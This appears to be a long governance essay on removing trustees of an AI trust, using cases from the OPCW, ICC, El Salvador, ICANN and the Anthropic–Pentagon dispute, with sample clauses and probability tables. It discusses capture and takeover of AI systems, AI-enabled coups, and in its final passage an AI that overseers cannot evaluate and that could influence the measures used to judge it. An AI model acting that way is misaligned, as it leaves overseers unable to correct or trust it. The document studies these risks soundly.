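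The tribunal's main concern was independence, because a fixed term protects the head of an organisation from political pressure only if the members cannot end it whenever they like. The tribunal did not rule out dismissal for grave misconduct, but the accused would first need a chance to defend themselves effectively before "an independent and impartial body", and Bustani never had that chance.

Bustani did not ask for his job back. The tribunal ordered the OPCW to pay him what he would have earned up to May 2005, minus anything he had received on leaving, plus 50,000 euros for moral injury and 5,000 euros in costs. He had asked for a million euros for moral injury, which he planned to give to an OPCW programme for developing countries. The OPCW had found a successor in about two months, so the United States still got the change of leadership it wanted.

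The international lawyer Jan Klabbers criticised the tribunal for treating a highly political decision as an employment matter. He thought it had brought the decision under the rule of law by ignoring what was political about it. *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* similarly points out that the head of an international organisation has a role beyond that of employee. Governments might reasonably lose faith in a director-general's judgement over something that would never justify dismissing a clerk.

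One can reply that the tribunal left governments free to dismiss a director-general for serious reasons, as long as they stated the reasons and held a fair hearing. But the criticism matters for an AI trust because its trustees may not be employees, and an employment tribunal might then refuse to hear their case. The trust's terms should therefore name a court or tribunal that can review a removal.

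### Leaders who faced no removal vote

The UN Charter has no rule for removing a Secretary-General either. In November 1996 Boutros Boutros-Ghali sought a second five-year term, and 14 of the 15 members of the Security Council supported him. The United States vetoed him, and Kofi Annan replaced him in January 1997. Because Boutros-Ghali's first term was ending, the United States did not have to prove he had done anything wrong. This is another reason to give trustees a single, non-renewable term.

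The World Bank's founding treaty lets its executive directors end the president's appointment whenever they decide to and lists no grounds for doing so. In 2007 a committee of directors found that the president, Paul Wolfowitz, had broken the Bank's rules by arranging a large pay rise for his partner, who worked there. In May he agreed to resign at the end of June, and in return the directors accepted his assurance that he had acted ethically and in good faith. They never voted on removing him. The negotiated exit was quicker than a contested dismissal, but it left the public with conflicting accounts of his conduct.

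The IMF has the same rule for its managing director. In September 2021 a report by WilmerHale, a law firm the World Bank had hired, said that Kristalina Georgieva had pressed staff to improve China's position in a ranking of countries' business rules when she was the Bank's chief executive. Georgieva, by then the IMF's managing director, denied this. The IMF's Executive Board could have dismissed her without any proof, but it held eight meetings on the report and heard from both the firm and Georgieva. In October, without announcing a vote, it declared its full confidence in her because the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly.

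### The removal of Karim Khan

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes, genocide and similar offences. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, lets its 125 member states remove the prosecutor for "serious misconduct" or a "serious breach" of duty. Removal requires an absolute majority, or 63 votes, in a secret ballot.

In May 2024 someone reported to the ICC's oversight office that the prosecutor, Karim Khan, had sexually harassed a member of his staff. Khan has always denied misconduct. The office closed the matter because the woman did not want to make a formal complaint, according to the *Q&A on the Disciplinary Proceedings involving the ICC Prosecutor* (2026) by the human rights federation FIDH and five other groups. After the allegations became public that October, the president of the ICC's Assembly of States Parties brought in UN investigators. Khan went on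 leave in May 2025, and his two deputies took over.

The investigators delivered their report in December 2025. According to press accounts, they found evidence to support the woman's story. The same month, the Assembly changed its rules for such cases. A panel of three judges then studied the report and in March 2026 reportedly advised that the material did not prove misconduct beyond reasonable doubt. But the panel also reportedly wrote that it could not say whether misconduct had occurred, because many factual disputes were unresolved.

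The Assembly's executive committee, the Bureau, voted in April to go ahead anyway, by 15 votes to 4 with 2 abstentions. It suspended Khan on 8 June. On 24 July the member states removed him by 82 votes to 13, with 15 abstentions (Just Security's *The Future of the Int'l Criminal Court*). He was the first chief prosecutor the ICC had removed (PBS News' *ICC chief prosecutor Karim Khan removed from post over sexual misconduct allegations* (2026)). The deputies stayed in charge, and by early September the Assembly had announced no timetable for electing a successor.

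Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the ICC, argues that the Bureau broke the new rules because they allowed it to depart from the panel's advice only if the panel had found some misconduct. FIDH cites another new rule that lets the Bureau recommend removal even when the panel finds no misconduct. Laucci accepts that the texts may conflict but argues that the rules he relies on rank higher. The states could have settled this question before the panel reported by drafting the rules more carefully.

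A fair removal can still look political if the rules change partway through. Khan had obtained an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and some of his supporters claimed that Israel had fabricated the allegations against him. Just Security finds no evidence for this and considers the investigation thorough. But it accepts that the states improvised parts of the procedure, which made it easier for Khan's side to present him as a victim.

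### Listed grounds or loss of confidence

A drafter can list the grounds for removal or let a majority remove a trustee it no longer trusts. In 2002, Douglas Scott, who led a Canadian group that monitored disarmament treaties, suggested a short list of grounds: corruption, disobeying the member states' directions, and exceeding one's legal powers. In a paper quoted by Disarmament Diplomacy, he argued that none of the roughly thirty American complaints against Bustani fit any of these grounds.

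A list of grounds for removal protects honest trustees who annoy a powerful government. But guilty trustees will look for gaps in the list, and nobody can foresee every way to misuse advanced AI. A loss-of-confidence rule has no gaps, and it lets whoever holds the removal power act even when the trustees have hidden the proof. But it also lets a majority dismiss trustees for being independent, or to gain control of the system.

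The ICC's rules are a compromise. They treat behaviour as serious misconduct if it is incompatible with the office and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the court's standing, its internal work or the course of justice. An AI trust could use a similar definition but should leave out harm to the trust's standing, because a rival could cause such harm with false accusations.

A better list would combine a few precise grounds with a general one, such as "any other serious breach of these terms". Deleting or withholding logs should be a separate ground, so that whoever holds the power of removal could dismiss trustees for destroying evidence even if it could no longer prove what the evidence contained.

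### Who investigates, and how much proof they need

The ICC split the investigation between UN investigators and judges. The investigators interviewed witnesses, but Laucci argues that they applied a lower standard of proof than the judges later did. The judges had only a written file and were instructed to classify the facts, not establish them. The case therefore reached the Bureau before anyone who had heard the witnesses had decided the most important question, whom to believe, by the judges' standard of proof.

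An AI trust could have an inspector gather the evidence and then a panel of judges question the witnesses and rule on the facts. The inspector needs to be as independent of the trustees as whoever has the power to remove them. The ICC's oversight office raised possible conflicts of interest when it said it would not object to an outside investigation.

The terms should also state the standard of proof. The three judges used "beyond reasonable doubt", as the tribunal in Geneva does in disciplinary cases. Karnavas points out in *The ICC at an Inflection Point* that the UN typically uses a lower standard, "clear and convincing evidence", even when someone could lose their job. Ordinary civil cases require only that a claim is more likely true than not.

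By the formula given earlier, a standard of proof stricter than "more likely than not" makes sense only if wrongly removing a trustee would do more harm than wrongly keeping one. Under "beyond reasonable doubt", a trustee who was 80% likely to be working for one government would probably keep control of the AI system.

### Notice and a hearing

Bustani knew the American charges and answered them in writing, but no impartial body considered his answers. Khan also made written submissions. His lawyers complained that he was not allowed to address the session that removed him, according to AsiaOne's *ICC chief prosecutor removed from post over sexual misconduct allegations* (2026). Laucci says that American sanctions kept Khan from attending because the Assembly met in New York.

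A government hosting the vote on an AI trustee could likewise refuse the trustee a visa. The terms should therefore let accused trustees speak by video link. The terms should also require the charges to name specific acts. If a trustee is told only that governments have lost confidence in her, she can't call witnesses to show that she didn't do what they suspect.

### Suspension and time limits

Under the ICC's rules, the Bureau can suspend a prosecutor if the allegations are serious enough. A suspended prosecutor keeps his salary, and suspension does not imply guilt. But the Bureau did not suspend Khan until more than two years after the first report, and he had spent the last year of that period on voluntary leave. Trustees who were secretly serving a government would be unlikely to step aside voluntarily, so the power to suspend them has to be usable within hours.

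Suspending a trustee of an AI system must also cut off their access to it. An accused trustee who still had a password could copy the model's weights during the investigation.

The two removals also took very different amounts of time. The United States got Bustani dismissed in about three months, which was too fast for an independent investigation, and nobody started one. The tribunal then took almost 15 months to rule the dismissal unlawful. In Khan's case, almost 27 months passed between the first report and the vote. Separate deadlines for the investigation, the hearing and the vote would prevent both a rushed dismissal and a drawn-out inquiry.

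### Counting the votes

Bustani and Khan lost by almost the same share of the yes and no votes, but far more of the ICC's members took part in the decision. Other voting rules would have led to different results:

| Votes needed for removal | Bustani: 48 for, 7 against, 145 members | Khan: 82 for, 13 against, 125 members |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of yes and no votes | Removed, with 87% | Removed, with 86% |
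| More than half of all members | Stays: 73 needed | Removed: 63 needed |
| Two-thirds of all members | Stays: 97 needed | Stays: 84 needed |

The Rome Statute allows an ICC judge to be removed only if two-thirds of the other judges recommend it and two-thirds of all member states vote for it. Under that rule, the member states' vote to remove Khan would have fallen two votes short.

Governments under pressure often abstain to avoid offending either side. If only yes and no votes count, abstentions help the accusers, who won with 48 of 145 members in 2002. If the rule requires a share of all members, abstentions and absences help the accused, and a government protecting guilty trustees only has to persuade others to stay away. Requiring a majority of all members is a reasonable compromise, because it prevents a small group from removing a trustee while most members abstain, and it is still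 achievable when a tenth of members are absent.

### The remedy for a wrongful removal

Bustani was compensated with money for losing his job, but money would do much less for the beneficiaries of an AI trust, who would be left with whoever had replaced the honest trustees. A trustee who wins an appeal should therefore normally return to office. To keep that practical, the removal holder should wait until the appeal ends before appointing a permanent successor.

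It is unclear whether Khan can appeal. According to Just Security, the ICC's legal texts provide no way to challenge the vote. FIDH calls the question unsettled, because the tribunal that heard Bustani's case has accepted complaints from ICC judges about their terms of employment but has never ruled on a removal. A legal opinion written before the vote predicted that Khan would probably win at the tribunal and be entitled to reinstatement, according to a news report republished by the Lemkin Institute. If he won after the states had elected someone else, two people would have a claim to the same office.

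### A sample clause for the nine trustees

The clause below assumes that a Council votes on removal. The Council could be an assembly, a group of states or some other body. Other parts of the trust's terms would set out how to appoint the Council, the Inspector, the Panel of three judges and the Tribunal.

1. **Grounds.** The Council may remove a trustee only for: (a) giving any government, company or person access to the system that these terms do not allow; (b) accepting or hiding a payment, promise or threat connected with the system's use; (c) destroying, altering or withholding records; or (d) any other serious breach of these terms. Loss of confidence alone is not a ground.
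2. **Investigation.** Any trustee, or any three members of the Council, may send the Inspector a written allegation. The Inspector must report to the Panel within 45 days.
3. **Suspension.** The Inspector may suspend a trustee on credible evidence of a ground. The suspension ends after three days unless a judge of the Panel confirms it, and after 90 days in any case. A suspended trustee keeps full pay but has no access to the system. The other trustees may act alone, but only to keep the system safe and running.
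4. **Hearing.** The Panel must give the trustee the charges and the substance of the evidence at least 14 days before the hearing. The trustee may attend in person or by video link, and may question witnesses. Within 30 days of the Inspector's report, the Panel must publish its decision on whether a ground is more likely than not to exist.
5. **Vote.** If the Panel finds a ground, the Council must vote on each trustee separately within 14 days. Removal needs a majority of all the Council's members. A resolution to remove a trustee must state the ground and the acts that support it. If the Council does not vote in time, the trustee loses office.
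6. **Appeal.** The trustee may appeal to the Tribunal within 14 days of losing office, and the Tribunal must decide within 60 days. Nobody may appoint a permanent successor before then. If the removal was unlawful, the Tribunal must return the trustee to office or, if the trustee's term has ended, award compensation.

Suppose one of the other four trustees reports to the Inspector that five colleagues are using the system for one government. The Inspector could suspend the five the same day. Even if everyone used all the time available, the Council would vote within 89 days, just before the suspensions expired. An appeal could add 74 days, for a total of 163. The five would stay off the system throughout, unless the Panel or the Council cleared them.

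If the five admitted the facts but claimed that a stronger government would keep the world safer, the Panel would need to decide only whether the terms allowed that government's access, not whether the claim was right. If the five had deleted the logs, the Panel could find against them on ground (c) instead.

Under this clause, the Council can't remove anyone unless the Panel finds a ground. Laucci wants a similar rule for the ICC, with states voting only after an independent body has found misconduct, though he would require proof beyond reasonable doubt. But if the favoured government bribed two of the Panel's three judges, the five would return to work. To guard against this, a drafter could let two-thirds of all the Council's members overrule the Panel. That threshold is high enough that the 82 states that removed Khan despite his panel's advice would not have met it.

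## Stopping the removal power from becoming a way to seize control

A government that wants the AI system for itself could use a removal clause against honest trustees. If there are nine trustees, the government could try to bribe five of them. But if whoever holds the removal power also chooses successors, the government can bribe them instead to replace all nine trustees with its own people. Anyone with both powers controls the AI, even if the trust's terms give them no say in how to use it.

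The threat of removal may be enough to give the government control over a trustee. A trustee who expects to lose office for refusing a request has a reason to grant it, especially if she thinks her replacement would grant it anyway. She may also believe that she can limit the damage by staying in office. If the threat works, no removal takes place, so there is nothing to appeal and the public may never learn of the threat.

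### How a government could take over the nine trustees

The most direct way to seize control through the removal power is to capture whoever holds it. If a protector holds it, only one person has to be captured. Under the sample clause, the government would need two of the Panel's three judges and a majority of the Council to remove a trustee by vote. But the trustee also loses office if the Council misses its deadline, so two judges and enough allies to delay the vote would be sufficient.

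A slower way is to remove honest trustees one at a time until the majority changes. Suppose three of the nine are already loyal to the government. If it can also fill vacancies, it has to remove only two of the six honest trustees to get a majority of five to four. If the seats stay empty, it has to remove four, so that its three outnumber the remaining two. Leaving the seats empty doubles the number of removals it needs, from 5 − *k* to 10 − 2*k* when *k* trustees are already loyal.

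| Loyal trustees at the start | Removals needed if the government fills the seats | Removals needed if the seats stay empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

If each removal has its own charge and comes months after the last, the takeover may look like ordinary discipline.

A government that can't appoint trustees may still be able to block appointments, as the United States did with the World Trade Organization's appeals body. To make empty seats less useful to such a government, the terms could require five votes for any important decision, however many trustees are in office. Three trustees loyal to the government then couldn't make these decisions alone. But the government could still paralyse the trust by removing five honest trustees and blocking their replacements.

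The sample clause lets the Inspector suspend a trustee for three days before a judge has to confirm the suspension. A corrupt Inspector could invent a security breach and suspend all nine trustees at once, and three days is long enough to copy a model's weights.

### Why an AI trust is a more tempting target

Spending $20 million to capture the protector of a $10 million family trust would make no sense, and if someone did take the trust's money, a court could order them to repay it. Control of the world's most capable AI system could be worth more than any bribe or fine, and whoever seized it could use it to resist the court.

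Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a broader version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought. Leaders of past coups needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. If AI systems can do these people's work and will obey whoever controls them, a very small group could take over a state.

This argument is about what AI could make possible, and nobody has yet carried out such a coup. A group that seized an AI system would still depend on the people who run power stations and data centres. The argument also applies to the trustees, who already have the control an attacker wants, so it supports a strong removal power as well as limits on that power.

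### El Salvador on 1 May 2021

El Salvador's Legislative Assembly elects the judges of the Supreme Court and can dismiss them under Article 186 of the constitution. Both decisions need two-thirds of its 84 members, or 56 votes. In early 2021, President Nayib Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas (New Ideas), won exactly 56 seats (Webber, 2021).

The new Assembly first met on 1 May and voted 64 to 19 to dismiss all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber, the part of the Supreme Court that can strike down laws and government orders. Three smaller parties voted with the ruling party, according to Alvarado, Arauz and Lazo. El Faro's *Bukele's Legislative Assembly Ousts Supreme Court Magistrates and Attorney General* (2021) reports that the judges ruled their dismissal unconstitutional, but police escorted their replacements into the building while Bukele mocked the dismissed judges on social media.

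Minutes after swearing in the new judges, the Assembly dismissed the attorney general, Raúl Melara, because of his alleged ties to an opposition party. The vote was 64 to 7, with 11 abstentions and two members absent (Morales Iglesias, 2021, *El Salvador Legislative Assembly removes Attorney General Raúl Melara*). The Assembly replaced him the same night.

The Assembly had the power to dismiss judges, but critics objected to how it used that power. Article 186 allows dismissal only for specific causes already set out in law. The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights group, called the charges vague in its statement *El Salvador* (2021) and linked them to rulings against the government's pandemic measures. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *IBA concern at dismissal of judges in El Salvador* (2021), the International Bar Association said the Assembly had not followed due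 process and cited a UN principle that judges should be removed only for incapacity or behaviour that makes them unfit for office.

Bukele's supporters could answer that voters had just given his party a landslide, and that an earlier Assembly had chosen the old judges. However, the new judges soon removed a limit on his power, ruling in September 2021 that a president could run for a second consecutive term. The chamber had earlier required a ten-year wait. Bukele won again in February 2024 with about 85% of the vote. In July 2025 the Assembly abolished the limit on re-election and lengthened the presidential term from five years to six.

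A high voting threshold did not protect the judges. The 64 votes were 76% of the Assembly, so even a three-quarters rule would have allowed the dismissals. A separate appointing body might have helped, because the Assembly could then have dismissed the judges but not installed its own replacements that night.

The Assembly also replaced the people who could overrule it. The Council in the sample clause could do the same if it could dismiss the judges of the Panel or the Tribunal. The Council should have no power to appoint, dismiss or stop paying these judges or the Inspector.

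### The US government and Anthropic

A government can also pressure an AI company without having the power to remove its leaders. The US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, has used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

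On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the military exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

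Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had not first given it a fair chance to respond. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But neither side disputed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has it. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic's chief executive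 that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's decision. Restrictions that Anthropic had built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over its use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

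The judges also disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The law covers anyone who might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority thought that Anthropic's conduct matters regardless of its motives, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade group that backed Anthropic in court. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

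Each side accuses the other of trying to seize control. Hegseth said Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

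On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November, so the designation it had upheld remained in force. Lin's ruling against the parallel designation was still in effect in late September.

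A court win might not bring back the business. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026).

Hegseth threatened Anthropic with much more than the loss of one contract, which a customer is normally free to end. Nobody removed the company's directors, but a government could put the same pressure on the trustees of an AI system if they depended on its business. The United States put such pressure on the OPCW when it threatened to withhold its dues.

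The case also shows why the person who declares an emergency in an AI trust should not be the one who decides whether it is real. Under the law the appeals court applied, the head of an agency must normally notify a supplier before excluding it, but can delay the notice by deciding that national security requires immediate action. Lin, applying the Constitution's guarantee of due process, found that the government had shown no urgency that justified skipping advance notice.

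### Choosing the successors

A drafter can bar the removal holder from choosing successors. As the table above shows, a government that captures only the removal holder must then remove twice as many honest trustees. This separation can delay replacements, because the appointing body may disagree about whom to choose or refuse to appoint anyone. The government could also capture the appointing body, but it would have to corrupt both institutions without either one reporting it.

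Naming successors before anyone has accused a trustee avoids most of the delay. With a public list of 20 people, the trust could fill a seat within days. But a government would know whom to bribe, and some of the 20 would become ill or take conflicting jobs. If the list had a fixed order, a government friendly with the first person on it would have a reason to invent charges against a trustee.

Drawing names by lottery reduces that incentive. Suppose the government has three loyal trustees in office and four loyal people on the list of 20. If it removes two honest trustees, it gains a majority only if both replacements are loyal, and the chance of that is 4/20 × 3/19, or about 3%. If it removes all six honest trustees, it needs at least two of the six replacements to be loyal, and the chance rises to about 34%.

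### A caretaker with very little power

Even a quick replacement leaves a gap between trustees. A caretaker can run the AI system during that gap, but an ambitious one is as dangerous as a bad trustee. The terms should let the caretaker fix faults, keep the system running for existing users and pause it if it becomes unsafe. They should forbid the caretaker to train a new model, move the weights or give anyone new access.

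If the five trustees secretly gave one government special access, a caretaker who changed nothing would leave that access in place. The caretaker therefore needs the power to cut off any disputed access.

A complete pause would protect better against misuse but could do serious harm. Despite its large budget, the Pentagon still had classified work to move off Anthropic's models more than six months after deciding to stop using them. A hospital might have no alternative system. Constantin reports that when the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June, Indian developers lost access overnight. A long pause could also let the developer of a rival system overtake the trust.

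Caretakers may want to stay. A fixed end date and a rule that no caretaker can become a trustee would reduce the temptation, although some of the best candidates might then refuse the job.

### Waiting periods and yearly limits

A waiting period before successors take full control gives judges time to reverse a wrongful removal. The sample clause already bars permanent successors until the appeal ends, which can take 74 days. In El Salvador, a wait of that length would have helped only if someone other than the dismissed judges could have ruled on their dismissal. The drawback is that a caretaker or a reduced group of trustees must run the system for more than two months and can't make important decisions.

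A limit on removals prevents a sudden purge. If the Council could remove only two trustees a year, a government with three loyal trustees would have only the 3% chance from the lottery example. It could try again the next year, but people would have time to notice the pattern.

The same limit would hamper an honest Council. In the original case, with five guilty trustees, removing two would give the honest trustees a majority of four to three, and two honest replacements would widen it to six to three. But the three remaining guilty trustees would still see secret papers and could pass them to the government they served. If seven of the nine were guilty, two removals would not end their majority. The Council therefore needs some way to exceed the limit, such as a two-thirds vote.

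### Keeping the remover from gaining

People are less likely to abuse the removal power if they can't benefit from it. The terms could bar anyone who investigates, judges or votes on a removal from becoming a trustee or caretaker for five years. They could also bar a government that supports a removal from getting better access to the system than other governments. The five-year ban would exclude some well-qualified people, and a government could get around these rules by sending a retired minister or using a friendly company.

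Some gains from a removal are impossible to prevent. If trustees in the United States lost office and the system paused for a month, China might benefit without receiving anything from the trust. A rule barring anyone who could benefit this way would exclude every major power.

Threats need a separate rule because they may sway a trustee without anyone being removed. Under the sample clause, hiding a threat connected with the system's use is already a ground for removal. Trustees should also have to report such a threat to the Tribunal within a day. The Tribunal could then publish it, unless publication would put someone in danger. These rules would not help a trustee who stayed silent because she feared for her family more than she feared removal.

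### Do these limits protect bad trustees?

A yearly limit makes a seizure harder but also helps guilty trustees stay in office, so a larger vote should be able to override it. Rules about successors, caretakers and personal gain don't protect guilty trustees in this way, because they apply only after the trustees have left. For example, choosing a replacement by lottery doesn't delay a guilty trustee's removal.

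The rules on successors and caretakers can also make it easier to justify removing a bad trustee. By the formula given earlier, the removal holder needs less certainty of guilt when a wrongful removal would do less harm. Much of that harm comes from the danger that an attacker will take the empty seats, which these rules reduce. Suppose wrongful and missed removals were equally harmful, and the rules then cut the harm of a wrongful removal to a quarter. The required probability of guilt would fall from 50% to 20%.

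The objection to waiting periods would be stronger if accused trustees stayed in control during the wait, but the sample clause cuts off their access when they are suspended. This means a false accusation may keep an honest trustee away from the job for months, and someone who wanted only to disrupt the trust would have succeeded.

A drafter could add the following terms to the six in the sample clause. The Registrar is an official of the Tribunal. Another part of the trust's terms would specify who chooses the list and the Caretaker. Neither the Council nor the trustees should choose them.

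7. **Successors.** The Council may not choose successors. When an appeal has failed or the time for appealing has passed, the Registrar must fill the seat within seven days by drawing a name at random from a published list of 20 people. Nobody may add a name to the list while a case is open.
8. **Votes.** Any change in who may use the system, or for what purpose, needs the votes of five trustees, even if some seats are empty.
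9. **Caretaker.** If fewer than three trustees can act, the Caretaker runs the system until at least three can, for no more than 180 days. The Caretaker may keep the system safe and running, cut off disputed access or pause the system, and may do nothing else. The same limits apply to trustees acting alone under term 3.
10. **Mass removals.** Removing more than two trustees within 12 months needs two-thirds of all the Council's members. If the Inspector suspends more than two trustees at once, a judge of the Panel must confirm this within 12 hours or the suspensions end.
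11. **No gain.** Nobody who investigated, judged or voted on a removal may become a trustee or the Caretaker within five years. No government that voted for a removal may receive better access to the system than other governments.

Term 10 conflicts with the last sentence of term 5, under which a trustee loses office if the Council misses its deadline. A government could therefore avoid the two-thirds vote by preventing the Council from meeting. The drafter should limit that sentence to the first two removals in any 12 months. For any further removals, the suspended trustees should stay off the system until the Council votes, and the Tribunal should be able to order a new vote within a week.

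## Requiring several independent bodies to agree

Under the sample clause, a government that captures the Council and two of the Panel's three judges can remove any trustee. A drafter can make this harder with multi-key removal, where a trustee loses office only if at least *k* of *n* separate bodies agree.

### How the numbers work

Suppose a hostile government has a 10% chance of capturing each of five bodies, independently. If one body held the whole power, the government would have a 10% chance of being able to misuse it. If three of the five must agree, the government has to capture at least three. The chance of capturing exactly *j* bodies is C(5, *j*) × 0.1^*j* × 0.9^(5−*j*), where C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* bodies out of five. Adding the chances for three, four and five bodies gives 0.86%.

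The same formula gives the chance of removing a bad trustee. Suppose each of the five bodies has an 80% chance of voting to remove a bad trustee, and otherwise fails to because of weak evidence, fear or bribery. At least three of the five then vote for removal 94% of the time, but all five do so only 33% of the time.

A three-of-five rule is better than a single body at preventing both wrongful removals and failures to remove a bad trustee. Requiring all five to agree makes wrongful removal very unlikely, but it gives each body a veto and leaves a bad trustee in office two times out of three.

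### A cause that sways every body at once

These results depend on the bodies failing independently. In practice, one government might be able to threaten all five, or all five might rely on the same inspector.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a government captures all five bodies at once, and each body's total risk of capture is still 10%. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that a bad trustee destroys the evidence all five need, and each body still votes correctly 80% of the time overall.

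| Bodies that must agree | Misuse, independent bodies | Misuse, with a common cause | Bad trustee removed, independent bodies | Bad trustee removed, with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single body | 10% | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 28% | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 7.4% | 99% | 90% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 5.1% | 94% | 89% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 74% | 81% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 33% | 50% |

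With a common cause, the three-of-five rule only cuts the risk of misuse from 10% to 5.1%. Requiring all five bodies to agree barely lowers that risk further, but it cuts the chance of removing a bad trustee from 89% to 50%. Nobody can measure these probabilities for real institutions. Still, once a common cause accounts for most of the risk, a drafter gains more by eliminating that cause than by requiring another vote.

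### ICANN's rule for recalling its board

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses. Until 2016 the US government oversaw this work through a contract. When the contract ended, somebody else had to be able to dismiss ICANN's board, and nobody could register all the world's internet users as members. ICANN gave the power to an association called the Empowered Community, which has five members:

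- the Address Supporting Organization, for the regional registries that distribute numerical addresses;
- the Country Code Names Supporting Organization, for managers of national domains such as .uk;
- the Generic Names Supporting Organization, for companies and other groups concerned with domains such as .com;
- the At-Large Advisory Committee, for individual users; and
- the Governmental Advisory Committee, for governments.

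Together they can dismiss every voting director except the president, 15 people in all. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) set out the steps:

1. Someone sends one of the five bodies a petition with reasons. That body has 21 days to accept it.
2. The body then has seven days to get the support of at least two others.
3. ICANN holds a public forum within the next 21 days, with at least one meeting in person.
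4. Each body has another 21 days to support the recall, object or abstain. Silence counts as abstention.
5. The directors lose office if at least four bodies support the recall and no more than one objects.

The process takes about 70 days, or longer if the forum waits for ICANN's next public meeting. The limit on objections has no effect on a recall, because four of the five bodies must support it, which leaves only one to object. The limit can affect decisions that need only three supporters, such as starting an independent review of the board's conduct.

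Governments lose their vote if an independent panel has found that the board broke its rules by following their advice. Removal then requires three of the other four bodies to agree.

Each director signs a conditional resignation before taking office, so directors can't keep their seats by refusing to resign. The resignation takes effect when the community gives notice of a valid recall. The community also names interim directors, who serve for up to 120 days. An AI trust could copy the advance resignation, but it should not let the bodies that remove directors also choose their successors.

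*Annex 04* (2015), from the CCWG-Accountability working group that designed these powers, states two aims. No participant should be able to use a power alone, and no single section of the community should be able to block its use. The four-of-five rule meets both aims, but any two bodies can block a recall by staying silent.

The rule has not changed since 2023. Notices from the Number Resource Organization and the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) show that later changes to specially protected bylaws were to other articles. ICANN's simplified guide mentions only one additional supporter at step 2, but the bylaws require two.

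### Has anyone used it?

The community appears never to have recalled the board. BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member* refers to a "low visible incidence" of recalls, removals of individual directors and budget rejections. It points out that this could mean the threat of recall makes the board behave or that the thresholds are too high to reach, but the public record doesn't show which.

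Two attempts to use lesser powers failed because no other body supported them. In one, in June 2025, the At-Large Advisory Committee sought reconsideration of the board's decision to keep postponing a review of ICANN's accountability. It needed the support of one other body within 21 days and got none, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Community Reconsideration Termination Notice* (2025). BTW Media reports that the country-code body shared the concern about delays but wanted to rethink the reviews before starting another.

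A year later the committee tried to block a bylaw change about the timing of such reviews. The Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) records that this petition also ended without a supporter. Neither case reached a public forum, so the bodies never discussed the complaints together as the bylaws intend.

A recall would need much more agreement than either petition. The country-code body's council, for example, can support a recall only by a majority of more than two-thirds. If each of the five bodies independently has an 80% chance of supporting a justified recall, the chance of getting the four needed is 74%. But if governments abstain, as they did on a bylaw change in July 2026, the other four must all agree, and the chance falls to 41%.

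### When nobody can understand the system

Rost identifies a common cause that could remain even if the five bodies shared nothing else. He starts with central banks. A bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor and eventually replace her. These checks can work separately because legislators, with help from economists, can judge for themselves whether the bank is controlling inflation.

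If an AI system is far more capable than its overseers, each of these checks depends on whether the overseers can evaluate what it did. If they can't, they won't know whether its explanation is honest, what to ask next or whether it deserves a penalty. Rost distinguishes this from ordinary secrecy. Better research tools may reveal a system's reasoning, but people might see every step and still be unable to follow it.

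Suppose the trustees give one country a model six months early because their AI system advises that this is safest for everyone. Judges, diplomats and an attorney general each ask experts whether the advice is sound. If no human expert can tell, all five bodies rely on the same AI system's account. Rost adds that such a system could predict and influence the measures people use to judge it.

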